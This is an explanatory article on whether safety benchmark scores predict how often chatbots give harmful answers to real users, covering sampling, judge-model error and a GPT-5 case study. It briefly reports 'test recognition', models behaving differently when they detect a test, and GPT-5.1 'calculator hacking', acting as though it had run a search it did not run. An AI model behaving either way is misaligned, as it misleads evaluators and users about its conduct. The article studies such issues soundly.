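# Do safety benchmark scores predict how often a model produces harmful output for real users?

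## What a benchmark score and a harm rate measure, and what it means for one to predict the other

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, mostly requests that a language model should decline or handle with care, and a rule for grading the answers. The score is the share of prompts the model answered safely, such as 94%, or unsafely, such as 6%. Developers run these benchmarks before releasing a model and publish the scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Outside testers use them to compare models from different companies.

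Readers often take a model's safety benchmark score as a sign of how much harm it will do once people use it. Outside researchers can rarely check this because they would need access to users' private conversations. The most direct comparison so far comes from a single developer, OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares test scores with harm rates measured in ChatGPT.

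### Curated prompts and real traffic

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, is an early set of 520 harmful instructions that researchers still use. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive alternatives instead of flat refusals, lists it as a common test of whether a model can resist producing unsafe content.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader set of 510 requests in seven subject areas, from cybercrime to harassment. The team had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies into one summary, and several of them then wrote requests by hand that would break a law or a widely held norm. They removed or rewrote requests with a plausible innocent use. One example they give of a request to avoid is a question about inserting custom DNA into a virus, since the students and researchers who might ask it plausibly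 far outnumber the people who would misuse the answer. To score a model, they turn each request into test prompts, collect the answers, and use a classifier to decide whether the model did the harmful thing or clearly tried to, so malware that doesn't run still counts. The share of prompts that get a harmful answer is the "attack success rate", a benchmark safety score in which higher means less safe.

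Real traffic, the conversations that users have with a deployed model, looks little like this. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to collect their transcripts, and gathered 1 million conversations with over 2.5 million turns. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took a random sample of these conversations and found that about 67% had two user turns or fewer and 3% were a single greeting. The people in WildChat were volunteers, and the newest chats date from May 2024, so present-day use probably differs.

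The OpenAI comparison uses more recent traffic, about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, but it also has gaps. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement, and they excluded enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and all traffic through OpenAI's API or its coding agent.

Harmful answers are so rare in ordinary chat that harm rates are usually given per 100,000 answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts a harm rate for one category, estimating that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from the model GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. At that rate, a service that produced ten million answers a day would produce about 860 violations a day. A judge model, which is a language model that labels another model's answers according to written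 instructions, decides which answers count as violations. The rate does not measure whether anyone was injured or what the user did next.

This rarity explains why people build curated test sets. If traffic contains 8.6 violations per 100,000 answers, a random sample of 520 answers, the size of AdvBench, has about a 4% chance of including even one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats this as a problem of weak evidence. If a tester wants to know whether a model fails on one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. If the choice is between one in 100 and one in 200, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve those odds. Designers therefore fill their sets with prompts that are likely to cause failures. They learn more from each prompt, but the test inputs no longer represent the inputs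 in deployment, which Kaur lists as a condition for any inference from a test to deployment.

### The harm rate as a sum

Sort all the requests that users send into types. Let *p* be the prevalence of a type, its share of all requests, and let *f* be the chance that the model answers a request of that type harmfully. Then, adding over all types,

harm rate = Σ *p* × *f*

This holds for any model and any way of sorting, provided the types do not overlap and together cover everything. "Everything" includes the great mass of harmless requests, where a model can still go wrong. A benchmark score has the same form with other ingredients. Write *w* for the share of the prompt set that the designers gave to a type, and *g* for the chance of a harmful answer on the particular prompts they picked:

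unsafe share on the benchmark = Σ *w* × *g*

Subtracting the harm rate from the benchmark's unsafe share splits the gap into two parts:

gap = Σ (*w* − *p*) × *g* + Σ *p* × (*g* − *f*)

The part with (*w* − *p*) comes from the mix of types, and the part with (*g* − *f*) from the choice of prompts within each type.

The mix can mislead even when every prompt on the benchmark is exactly as hard as its counterparts in real use. The figures here are invented:

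| Type of request | Requests per 100,000 | Share of benchmark | Older model: harmful answers | Newer model: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassing text | 200 | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| Weapons instructions | 10 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| All other requests | 99,790 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The unsafe share on the benchmark falls from 15% for the older model to 10% for the newer one. But the harm rate rises from about 32 to about 40 per 100,000, because the newer model handles harassing requests worse, and those are twenty times as common as weapons requests. Nearly a third of the older model's harmful answers come from the bottom row, which the benchmark leaves out. Someone who worries far more about weapons than insults might still reasonably prefer the newer model, because the harm rate counts every harmful answer equally, however severe.

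Real benchmarks set their mix of requests in a similar way. In HarmBench, 100 of the 510 requests ask for copyrighted material, but the designers did not choose that share to match what users ask for. They also filtered out requests that could be read as innocent, which real users often send.

The choice of prompts within a type can raise or lower a score. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of production conversations on which earlier models misbehaved, makes failure more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the set are "not representative of average production traffic". For harassment, Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21.0% of the Challenging Prompts and to 63.4 of every 100,000 requests in ChatGPT, a difference of about 330 times. The gap reflects both the rarity of provocative requests and the difficulty of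 the selected ones, and the two numbers alone can't separate these effects. Developers also change the difficulty over time. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI reported results on a newer set beside its standard one and told readers to expect lower scores, because it had built the newer set to be harder.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) isolates the effect of rewriting prompts. It tested 14 models on an older benchmark, AIR-BENCH 2024, and on modernised prompts, using the same judge model and the same scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). The average score was 0.06 lower on the modernised prompts. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.20, while the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B rose slightly, so the new wording changed the gaps between models' scores as well as the average.

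In medicine, models have scored much higher on a benchmark than with real users. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomised trial in which models identified the right condition 95% of the time from complete, doctor-written prompts. Accuracy was 83% with single questions written by patients, 64% when patients' questions were spread over several turns, and 34% when real users worked with the model and made the decision themselves. These figures measure accuracy, not harmful content, and the size of each drop depends on the order in which the benchmark's assumptions are relaxed. Still, the first two drops came from changing who wrote the request and whether the conversation continued, and any chat benchmark can differ from real use in these ways.

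A model may also behave differently on identical requests if it can tell a test from ordinary use, a tendency called test recognition. The system tested may also differ from the one people use. OpenAI runs the Challenging Prompts on the model without the filters that surround it in ChatGPT. By contrast, the perfect 1.00 scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on *AIR-BENCH Live* came entirely from moderation in the developers' interfaces, which blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model.

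Most safety benchmarks don't estimate how common the situations they test are in real use. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. Of these, 166 (79%) use the share of passes and failures as their main or only measure, and only 36 distinguish degrees of severity. Most test only risks that the designers had defined in advance (170, or 81%) and use isolated single-turn exchanges (143). The team read English-language papers, added benchmarks until new batches stopped revealing new patterns, and divided the coding among themselves with cross-checks. They ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative trends, which seems right for categories that need this much judgement.

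The 81% matters for forecasting because a failure that nobody has listed gets no weight in the score, however common it is. GPT-5.1, for example, used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. In ChatGPT traffic, the later GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 answers, more than half its rate for harassment. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each category's failure rate by its prevalence in real use. That corrects the mix of categories by replacing *w* with *p*, but it keeps the benchmark's own *g*, so it doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between benchmark prompts and real ones within a category.

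### Level, direction and order

A benchmark score might be a useful predictor of the harm rate even if the two are on very different scales. How useful it is depends on what a reader wants to use it for.

The most demanding use of a benchmark score is to predict how many harmful answers a model will give per 100,000. This requires converting the score into a rate, for instance by fitting a line through the scores and harm rates of earlier models, because an unsafe share of 21% on a benchmark is not a forecast of 21,000 harmful answers per 100,000. Williams and colleagues measure how far a forecast misses by its multiplicative error, the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. A forecast of 20 per 100,000 has an error of 2.5 if the actual rate is 50, and so does a forecast of 50 if the actual rate is 20. A perfect forecast has an error of 1. A ratio is more useful here than a difference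 because a miss of 30 per 100,000 is trivial for a behaviour that occurs 1,000 times per 100,000 but enormous for one that occurs twice.

To avoid dividing by zero when a sample contains no cases, Williams and colleagues estimate the rate from *K* cases in *N* answers as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). No cases in 100,000 answers then gives a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000. If the actual rate is 2 per 100,000, that forecast is off by a factor of 4, even though the sample had only two fewer cases than the actual rate would produce on average. Large errors in very rare categories therefore deserve some suspicion.

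A developer about to replace one model with another may care only about whether each kind of harmful output, such as harassment or self-harm content, will become more or less common. A benchmark can then be judged by how often it predicts the direction of change correctly, across all the categories and releases in a study. Guessing gets about half right. If a benchmark gets 14 of 20 right, random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time, and the evidence is weaker than that suggests when categories tend to rise and fall together. The share also depends on how a study treats ties and small changes. Williams and colleagues count a tie on the benchmark as a wrong prediction, and their main result includes only behaviours whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, since smaller changes are hard to tell from noise.

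Forecasts can be close to the actual harm rates and still get the direction of change wrong. Suppose the actual rate is 30 for the old model and 40 for the new one, and the forecasts are 45 and 35. These are off by factors of only 1.5 and about 1.1, but they show the rate falling when it rose. Conversely, a score can reliably rise and fall with the harm rate even if its values are nothing like the rate.

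Someone choosing among several models needs their order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. Rank the *n* models by benchmark score and again by harm rate, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are exactly opposite, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. A rank reversal occurs when two models appear in one order on the first list and the opposite order on the second. A simpler measure is the share of model pairs that are in the same order on both lists.

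With few models, a benchmark can closely match the harm-rate order by chance. Five models can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, all equally likely if the benchmark is unrelated to the harm rate. One matches the harm-rate order perfectly. Four more differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, which changes two ranks by one place each and gives a rank correlation of ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Chance produces a correlation of at least 0.9 in 5 of 120 cases, or 4.2%, just under the customary 5% significance level. Three more orders have two separate swaps of neighbours and a ρ of 0.8, so chance produces a correlation of at least 0.8 in 8 of 120 cases, or 6.7%. A correlation of 0.8 across five models is therefore not statistically significant. With four models, only a perfect match is significant, and with three, no result can be.

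That applies to a one-sided test, which checks only whether the orders agree. A two-sided test also counts a reversed order as a finding, and under it even a rank correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant with five models.

Sheahan and Carroll faced this limit when they compared rates from WildChat prompts with rates in ChatGPT, because they had five OpenAI models to rank. They ranked the models separately in each of 18 categories of bad behaviour, averaged the correlations, and tested the average. Pooling the categories adds evidence, but less than 18 independent comparisons would if a model that does badly in one category tends to do badly in others.

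## Sampling real conversations and grading the answers

Measuring a harm rate requires sampling answers from real traffic and deciding which are harmful. Errors in either step can be larger than the difference between two models' harm rates.

### Where the conversations come from

A developer's own logs are the best source because they contain real users' conversations with the model. Sheahan and Carroll used roughly 200,000 or more ChatGPT conversations per model to estimate how often OpenAI's models produced harmful output in production. They released only aggregate figures to protect users' privacy, so nobody outside OpenAI can draw a different sample or regrade the answers.

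Outsiders have to use public collections such as WildChat. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released another million conversations, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, from their free website, where visitors could chat with any of 25 models or compare two side by side. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled about 10,000 opening messages sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot on the same group's site. The newer *sharetrawl* collects chats that people published through the share links of ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and six other services.

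| Collection | Users | Selection | Period | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's logs | ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data | Recent traffic, without enterprise accounts, temporary chats or attachments | August 2025 to March 2026 | OpenAI |
| WildChat | Volunteers who traded their transcripts for free access | About 1 million conversations with two free chatbots | April 2023 to May 2024 | Anyone |
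| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a model-testing site, from 210,479 IP addresses | 1 million conversations, minus those in which the team found personal details | April to August 2023 | Anyone |
| ToxicChat | Anonymous visitors to the Vicuna demo | Random sample of opening messages, after cleaning | 30 March to 12 April 2023 | Applicants, through a request form |
| *sharetrawl* | People who chose to publish a chat | 244,484 conversations whose links the maintainers found | Mostly 2025 and 2026 | Researchers whom the maintainers approve |

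None of the public collections represents the users of a commercial chatbot. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes WildChat, warns that its service mostly attracted developers and other people in IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on a site with registration. The large share of programmers probably lowers the prevalence of harmful requests and the anonymity probably raises it, but nobody has measured the net effect. A later edition of WildChat runs to July 2025. According to the maintainers of *sharetrawl*, public sets usually lag live traffic by six to twelve months, and some editions redact harmful answers, so those editions can't be used to estimate a harm rate. The *sharetrawl* set is more recent, but it is skewed toward funny, impressive or outrageous chats because those are the ones people share.

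Many visitors to the LMSYS site came to test the models. Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of near-identical prompts that someone had probably submitted by script. They asked users for consent through the site's terms of use and kept unsafe conversations in the released dataset, so researchers can still use it to study harm.

The LMSYS data also show why harm rates are hard to compare between models with different users. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged a model answer in 21.6% of conversations with Vicuna-33B and in 2.7% of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B. Most of this eightfold gap came from what people asked, because the same filter flagged a user message in 22.8% of the Vicuna-33B conversations and only 3.2% of the Vicuna-13B ones.

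In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) found a similar pattern across 24 models in the English part of the data, though they studied hostility from users rather than harmful answers. The share of conversations with a harassing user message ranged from 0.54% for claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b. Most of this spread was present in the opening message, before the model had written anything. The highest rate was about 36 times the lowest in first messages, but about 7 times in later ones. Some models attract more hostile users, though some people may also tailor their opening to the model they have picked. Either way, a fair comparison has to give every model the same conversations, which is the idea behind replay and the reason researchers use WildChat for forecasting.

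### Random samples and filtered ones

In a uniform sample, every answer in the traffic has the same chance of selection, so the share of harmful answers in the sample estimates the harm rate. A sample of messages flagged by a toxicity filter can't be used to estimate that rate in the same way, because it leaves out the harmless traffic that makes up most of the total.

ToxicChat shows that a filter can save labelling work without spoiling the sample. Lin and colleagues drew messages at random and, in the first stage, ran 7,599 of them through Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer. They kept the 4,668 messages with very low scores and counted them as non-toxic, and four researchers labelled the other 2,931. If the team had published only the messages that people read, the toxic share would have been up to two and a half times as high. In a trial on 720 messages, the filter would have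 missed 1 in 48 toxic messages.

Of the 10,166 messages in the final set, 7.10% are toxic. That figure describes what people asked in their opening messages on one demo, over two weeks in 2023, almost entirely in English. It gives some information about prevalence, *p* in the previous section's sum, but none about *f*, the chance of a harmful answer, so it is not a harm rate.

A prompt's label can be a poor guide to whether the answers to it are harmful. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and graded the answers. The original datasets labelled about half of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 answers were harmful. The prompt and answer labels agreed in 50.46% of cases, about what chance would produce. Part of the mismatch arises because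 two of the four prompt sources use "malicious" to mean an attempt to override the model's instructions. The models also differed from each other. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

Despite its name, WildJailbreak consists of 262,000 synthetic prompt-response pairs rather than real attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how the team built it. They took chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that OpenAI's filter had flagged, kept the prompts that led a lightly safety-trained model to answer harmfully, and identified the jailbreak tactics in them. They then had language models combine these tactics into new prompts. The dataset also includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to discourage needless refusals. The tactics come from real conversations, but how often they appear in the dataset depends on the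 team's method.

The training set for the moderation filter in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) is similar. Only 1,888 of its 86,759 items (2.2%) are messages from real users, and the researchers chose exactly half of those to be harmful. That balance is useful for training a classifier, but it doesn't show how often users send harmful messages.

Sampling more heavily from risky material is legitimate if the calculation undoes it afterwards. Suppose a cheap classifier marks 1,000 of 100,000 answers as risky. Reviewers grade all of these and a random 990 of the other 99,000, and they find 40 harmful answers in the risky group and one in the rest. The raw share is 41 out of 1,990, or 2.1%. But each answer from the low-risk group stands for 100 like it, so the estimate is 40 + 100 = 140 harmful answers per 100,000. In general, if *q* is an answer's chance of selection and *h* is 1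 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate is

harm rate ≈ Σ (*h*/*q*) / Σ (1/*q*)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a version of this formula to estimate each day what share of views goes to posts that break a policy. The system favours posts with many views and high risk scores, but it gives every post some chance of selection, so harm that the risk classifier misses can still enter the estimate.

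The drawback is that the estimate becomes less stable. In the invented example, a single harmful answer from the low-risk group accounts for 100 of the estimated 140. The estimate would have been 40 with no such answer and 240 with two. Dobi and colleagues therefore track the effective sample size, which is the size of the evenly weighted sample that would give the same precision, and they advise against relying on the risk score more than necessary.

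### How many answers a rare harm requires

If harmful answers occur at a rate *r*, the chance that *n* independent answers include none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. At a rate of 3 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 answers contains three harmful ones on average and has about a 95% chance (1 − e^(−3)) of containing at least one. Sheahan and Carroll used this calculation to describe how rare harmful answers could be and still be likely to appear in their random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations.

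By the same arithmetic, a tester who finds no harmful answers in a sample of 100,000 can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 per 100,000. If the sample is only 1,000 answers, that limit rises to about 300 per 100,000, far above the rates in most of OpenAI's categories.

Detecting a harm takes much less data than measuring how often it occurs. A count of *k* cases has a standard error of about √*k*, so estimating the rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, takes about 96 cases. If the harm occurs in 3 of every 100,000 answers, finding that many cases means grading about 3.2 million answers.

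Comparing two models also takes many graded answers when harmful output is rare. With 100,000 answers from each model, rates of 50 and 25 per 100,000 would produce about 50 and 25 cases, a difference of nearly three standard errors. Rates of 6 and 3 per 100,000 also differ by a factor of two, but they would produce about six and three cases, a difference of only one standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller difference at the 5% significance level, a tester would need nearly 800,000 answers from each model.

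These calculations assume independent answers, and chat data often break that assumption. In the LMSYS data, Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4% of the flagged user messages exactly repeated an earlier flagged message, and one jailbreak template accounted for 191 of them. A thousand answers to copies of a few prompts give much less information than a thousand answers to different prompts. Removing every duplicate isn't always right, since real users do send the same message, but if one script sent all 191 copies, they reflect one person's habits.

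It also matters whether evaluators sample conversations or answers. An evaluator who picks conversations at random and grades one answer from each gives a single exchange the same weight as a twenty-turn chat. The harm rate is a share of answers, so the evaluator should weight each conversation by its length. Otherwise the result depends on how harm varies over a conversation. In the LMSYS data, OpenAI's filter flagged 4.03% of opening user messages and 3.25% of later ones, so a set of opening messages such as ToxicChat may overstate how common toxic requests are on that kind of site.

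### Errors in the grading

Few teams can afford to have people read 100,000 answers, so they use a judge model. Its quality comes down to its recall, the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Together these determine the rate it reports:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

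For example, one model might have a true harm rate of 50 per 100,000 and another 25, while the judge has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Per 100,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 50 | 25 |
| Harmful and flagged | 45 | 22.5 |
| Harmless but flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Measured rate | 145 | 122 |

Model A's true rate of harmful answers is twice model B's, but its measured rate is only about 1.2 times as high. The judge grades 99.9% of harmless answers correctly, but there are so many of them that its false flags outnumber the harmful answers, and fewer than a third of the answers it flags for model A are harmful. These false flags also add noise. With a perfect judge, about 100,000 answers from each model would usually reveal the difference, but with this one a tester needs more than 400,000.

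Missed cases distort a comparison between models less than false positives do. If the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers from both models, both measured rates fall by 10% and their ratio stays the same. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, subject to a minimum recall. They calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

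If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judge models. It recovers the example's true rates of 50 and 25 only because the false-positive rate is known exactly. If the judge's real false-positive rate on model A's answers were 0.12% and the tester still assumed 0.1%, the measured rate would be 165 and the corrected rate would be 72 instead of 50.

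Measuring the false-positive rate that precisely takes a huge labelled set. If people label 10,000 harmless answers, a judge with a rate of 0.1% will wrongly flag about ten, but the count could easily be four or seventeen by chance. Having people read everything the judge flags takes less work. For the two models above, that is fewer than 300 answers per 200,000. If the reviewers remove the false alarms, about 45 and 22 cases remain, which restores the twofold difference.

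In the LMSYS audit by Zeng and colleagues, checking a sample of flagged messages cut the estimated rate of mistreatment of the assistant from 3.00% of user messages to 0.90%. A language model graded the sample, and an author rechecked some of its labels. Most of the flags were wrong. Precision was 82.4% for jailbreak attempts but only 11.5% for profanity, where many hits came from fiction or quoted text. The corrected rate leaves out cases that the detectors missed, and a check of 29 unflagged messages found four such cases.

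Very low recall is a different problem, because checking the flagged answers won't reveal it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions for real users. Its recall was about 0.2, and on one set of conversations it reported no defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover the true rate from a reported rate of zero. If such a judge never raised false alarms and flagged 10% of cases, the true rate would be about 50%. The paper gives this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it measured recall on types of defect, not on single turns.

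Grading a random sample of the conversations the judge rejected can show how many harmful ones it missed, but for rare harms the sample has to be enormous. In *sharetrawl*, a cheap model screens every conversation and a stronger one grades those that pass. When the maintainers sent 2,000 of the rejected conversations to the stronger model, it flagged one, or 0.05%. That rate is negligible for their data, where the graders flag about 6% of conversations, mostly for misinformation. But 0.05% is 50 per 100,000, so for a harm as rare as model A's, the same screening could miss every case.

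People also disagree about harm, so even the "true" rate depends on who sets the standard. A judge model can match one reasonable reader closely and still seem badly wrong to another. Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 answers. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, while the judge model marked 163, close to the first person's count. For *WildGuard*, Rao and colleagues asked three annotators whether each answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harm.

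### What the choice of judge does to rankings

A judge that is too strict with every model might still rank the models correctly. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested this with answers from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every answer under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The instructions told it either to check each claim separately or to judge the answer as a whole, and some also gave it the persona of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

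DeepSeek V3's harmful share ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions. Rewording the instructions while keeping the same method and persona changed it by up to 20.1 percentage points. The ranking of the models changed less. Zhang compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The mean was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, and a single swapped pair gives a tau of 0.87, so two sets of instructions typically disagreed about one pair or none.

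The swaps occurred mainly among models with similar scores. Under one prompt, GLM-5's harmful-answer rate was 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 5.8%, while under another the rates were 15.0% and 16.8%. When Zhang repeatedly redrew the 400 requests at random, at least two prompts ranked this pair differently in 83.6% of the redraws. DeepSeek V3 came last under every prompt. When the gradings were spread over three judge models, the mean tau fell to 0.74, but that design couldn't separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which instructions were right.

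The wording matters more for some kinds of harm than others. Results for copyright requests, a quarter of the set, varied by 39.6 points, perhaps because people disagree about when a paraphrase infringes. Results for harassment stayed the same because the judge found no harassing answers under any prompt.

Two graders can also disagree about which model is more harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic graders on the same 1,040 answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3 to jailbreak prompts. Depending on the grader, the share of one model's answers marked harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. HarmBench's classifier marked 4.4% of Llama 2's answers harmful and 1.9% of Llama 3's, while OpenAI's moderation filter marked 3.5% of Llama 2's and 7.7% of Llama 3's. One author's labels showed little difference, with 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for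 Llama 3. Most of the extra Llama 3 answers that the filter flagged were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. HarmBench's classifier mostly missed Llama 3's fake news and fake reviews.

The way ambiguous answers are counted can change a model's rank even when the judge stays the same. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) collected 715,312 gradings of 26 small models, with up to 4 billion parameters. Answers were graded from 0 for harmful to 1 for safe, with 0.5 for ambiguous. They then recomputed the rankings with ambiguous answers counted as harmful, as safe, as something in between, or not at all, and compared the effect on two benchmarks for 16 of the models. On HarmBench, where GPT-4o called 55% of the answers ambiguous, a model's rank moved by an average of 7.44 places between the most and least favourable treatments. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short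 and plainly unsafe requests, only 6% of the answers were ambiguous and ranks moved by an average of 0.75 places.

Many of the ambiguous answers were incoherent or off topic, so a weak model could move up or down the rankings because its answers made no sense. Shaik and colleagues found far fewer ambiguous labels among larger models on one benchmark, which suggests that this problem affects rankings of the leading chatbots less.

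All of these ranking studies used curated prompts. In real conversations, the share of turns flagged can depend heavily on the grader. The automatic classifiers Detoxify and Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 1.69% and 4.80%, respectively, of the same 1,985,426 turns in *sharetrawl*. The ranking of models may depend less on the grader. When Sheahan and Carroll graded 15 models' answers to WildChat prompts and then replaced their GPT-5-series judge with the older OpenAI model o3, only 5 of 105 model pairs switched order. However, both judges came from OpenAI and could make the same mistakes.

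## Checking hard-prompt scores against production rates: four GPT-5 releases

Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI released four versions of the reasoning model in ChatGPT: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues published a benchmark score and a measured harm rate for each version in nine categories of forbidden content, so readers can compare the two directly. The benchmark is Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI uses for system cards and launch decisions, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026).

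### The prompts and the traffic

According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI built Challenging Prompts because recent models handled its older test set almost perfectly, so that set no longer showed small changes in safety. For the new set, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports the share of answers that do not break policy. The figures below give the remaining, unsafe share, so that a higher number is worse both on the benchmark and in traffic.

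The nine categories are harassment, hate, extremism, self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence, violent wrongdoing and non-violent wrongdoing. "Violence" means gory depictions, and OpenAI later renamed the category "gore". "Violent wrongdoing" means helping with violent crime.

To measure harm rates, Williams and colleagues sampled about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They also excluded OpenAI employees. The GPT-5.4 sample covers 12 to 26 March 2026, starting a week after release. The judge model, GPT-5 set to reason at length, labelled only the final answer in each conversation.

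### Did scores and harm rates move together?

Nine categories and three changes of model give 27 comparisons. The unsafe share on Challenging Prompts moved in the same direction as the production harm rate in 16 of them (59%). Random guessing would do at least that well 22% of the time. Many of the 27 harm rates barely moved, so Williams and colleagues focus on the 13 that changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The benchmark correctly predicted the direction of 7 of these changes (54%), while replaying real conversations through the new model correctly predicted 12 (92%).

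| Change of model | Category | Harm rate per 100,000 | Unsafe share on the benchmark | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.0% → 0.0% | Tie |
| | Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 → 9.4 | 0.9% → 8.7% | Yes |
| | Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 11.7% → 15.9% | Yes |
| | Harassment | 32.0 → 70.4 | 24.1% → 29.4% | Yes |
| | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% | No |
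| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Extremism | 2.0 → 0.8 | 0.0% → 0.0% | Tie |
| | Hate | 38.0 → 17.8 | 15.9% → 2.1% | Yes |
| | Non-violent wrongdoing | 23.6 → 13.2 | 16.3% → 7.7% | Yes |
| | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% | No |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.0% → 0.0% | Tie |
| | Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 2.1% → 5.7% | Yes |
| | Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 12.3 | 0.9% → 3.4% | Yes |
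| | Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% | No |

Three of the six misses are ties in extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to any extremism prompt, so the score never changed. Counting a tie as a miss is fair if the question is whether the benchmark would have given any warning. Still, the fall in the production rate from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 probably reflects a drop from about four cases to two, which could easily be chance. Without the ties, the benchmark predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 10 comparisons, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. Always guessing "up" would have been right in 8 of the 13 comparisons, ties included.

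The 27 comparisons are also not fully independent. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the unsafe share rose in all eight categories other than extremism, and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 it fell in all eight. The harm rates were more mixed. Five rose and four fell at the first change, and three rose and six fell at the second. In both cases the benchmark scores amounted to one prediction for the whole model and did not help predict which kinds of harm would become more common.

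Scores predicted the direction of change in harm rates much better for GPT-5.4. Compared with GPT-5.2, its score moved in the same direction as the harm rate in seven of the eight categories that weren't tied, but most of the score changes were small. OpenAI's system card described the two models as generally on par, with statistically significant improvements only in non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm. A reader who followed the usual advice to ignore insignificant differences would have expected little change in hate, where the harm rate more than doubled. All four large changes in harm rate at this release were in categories without a significant change in score.

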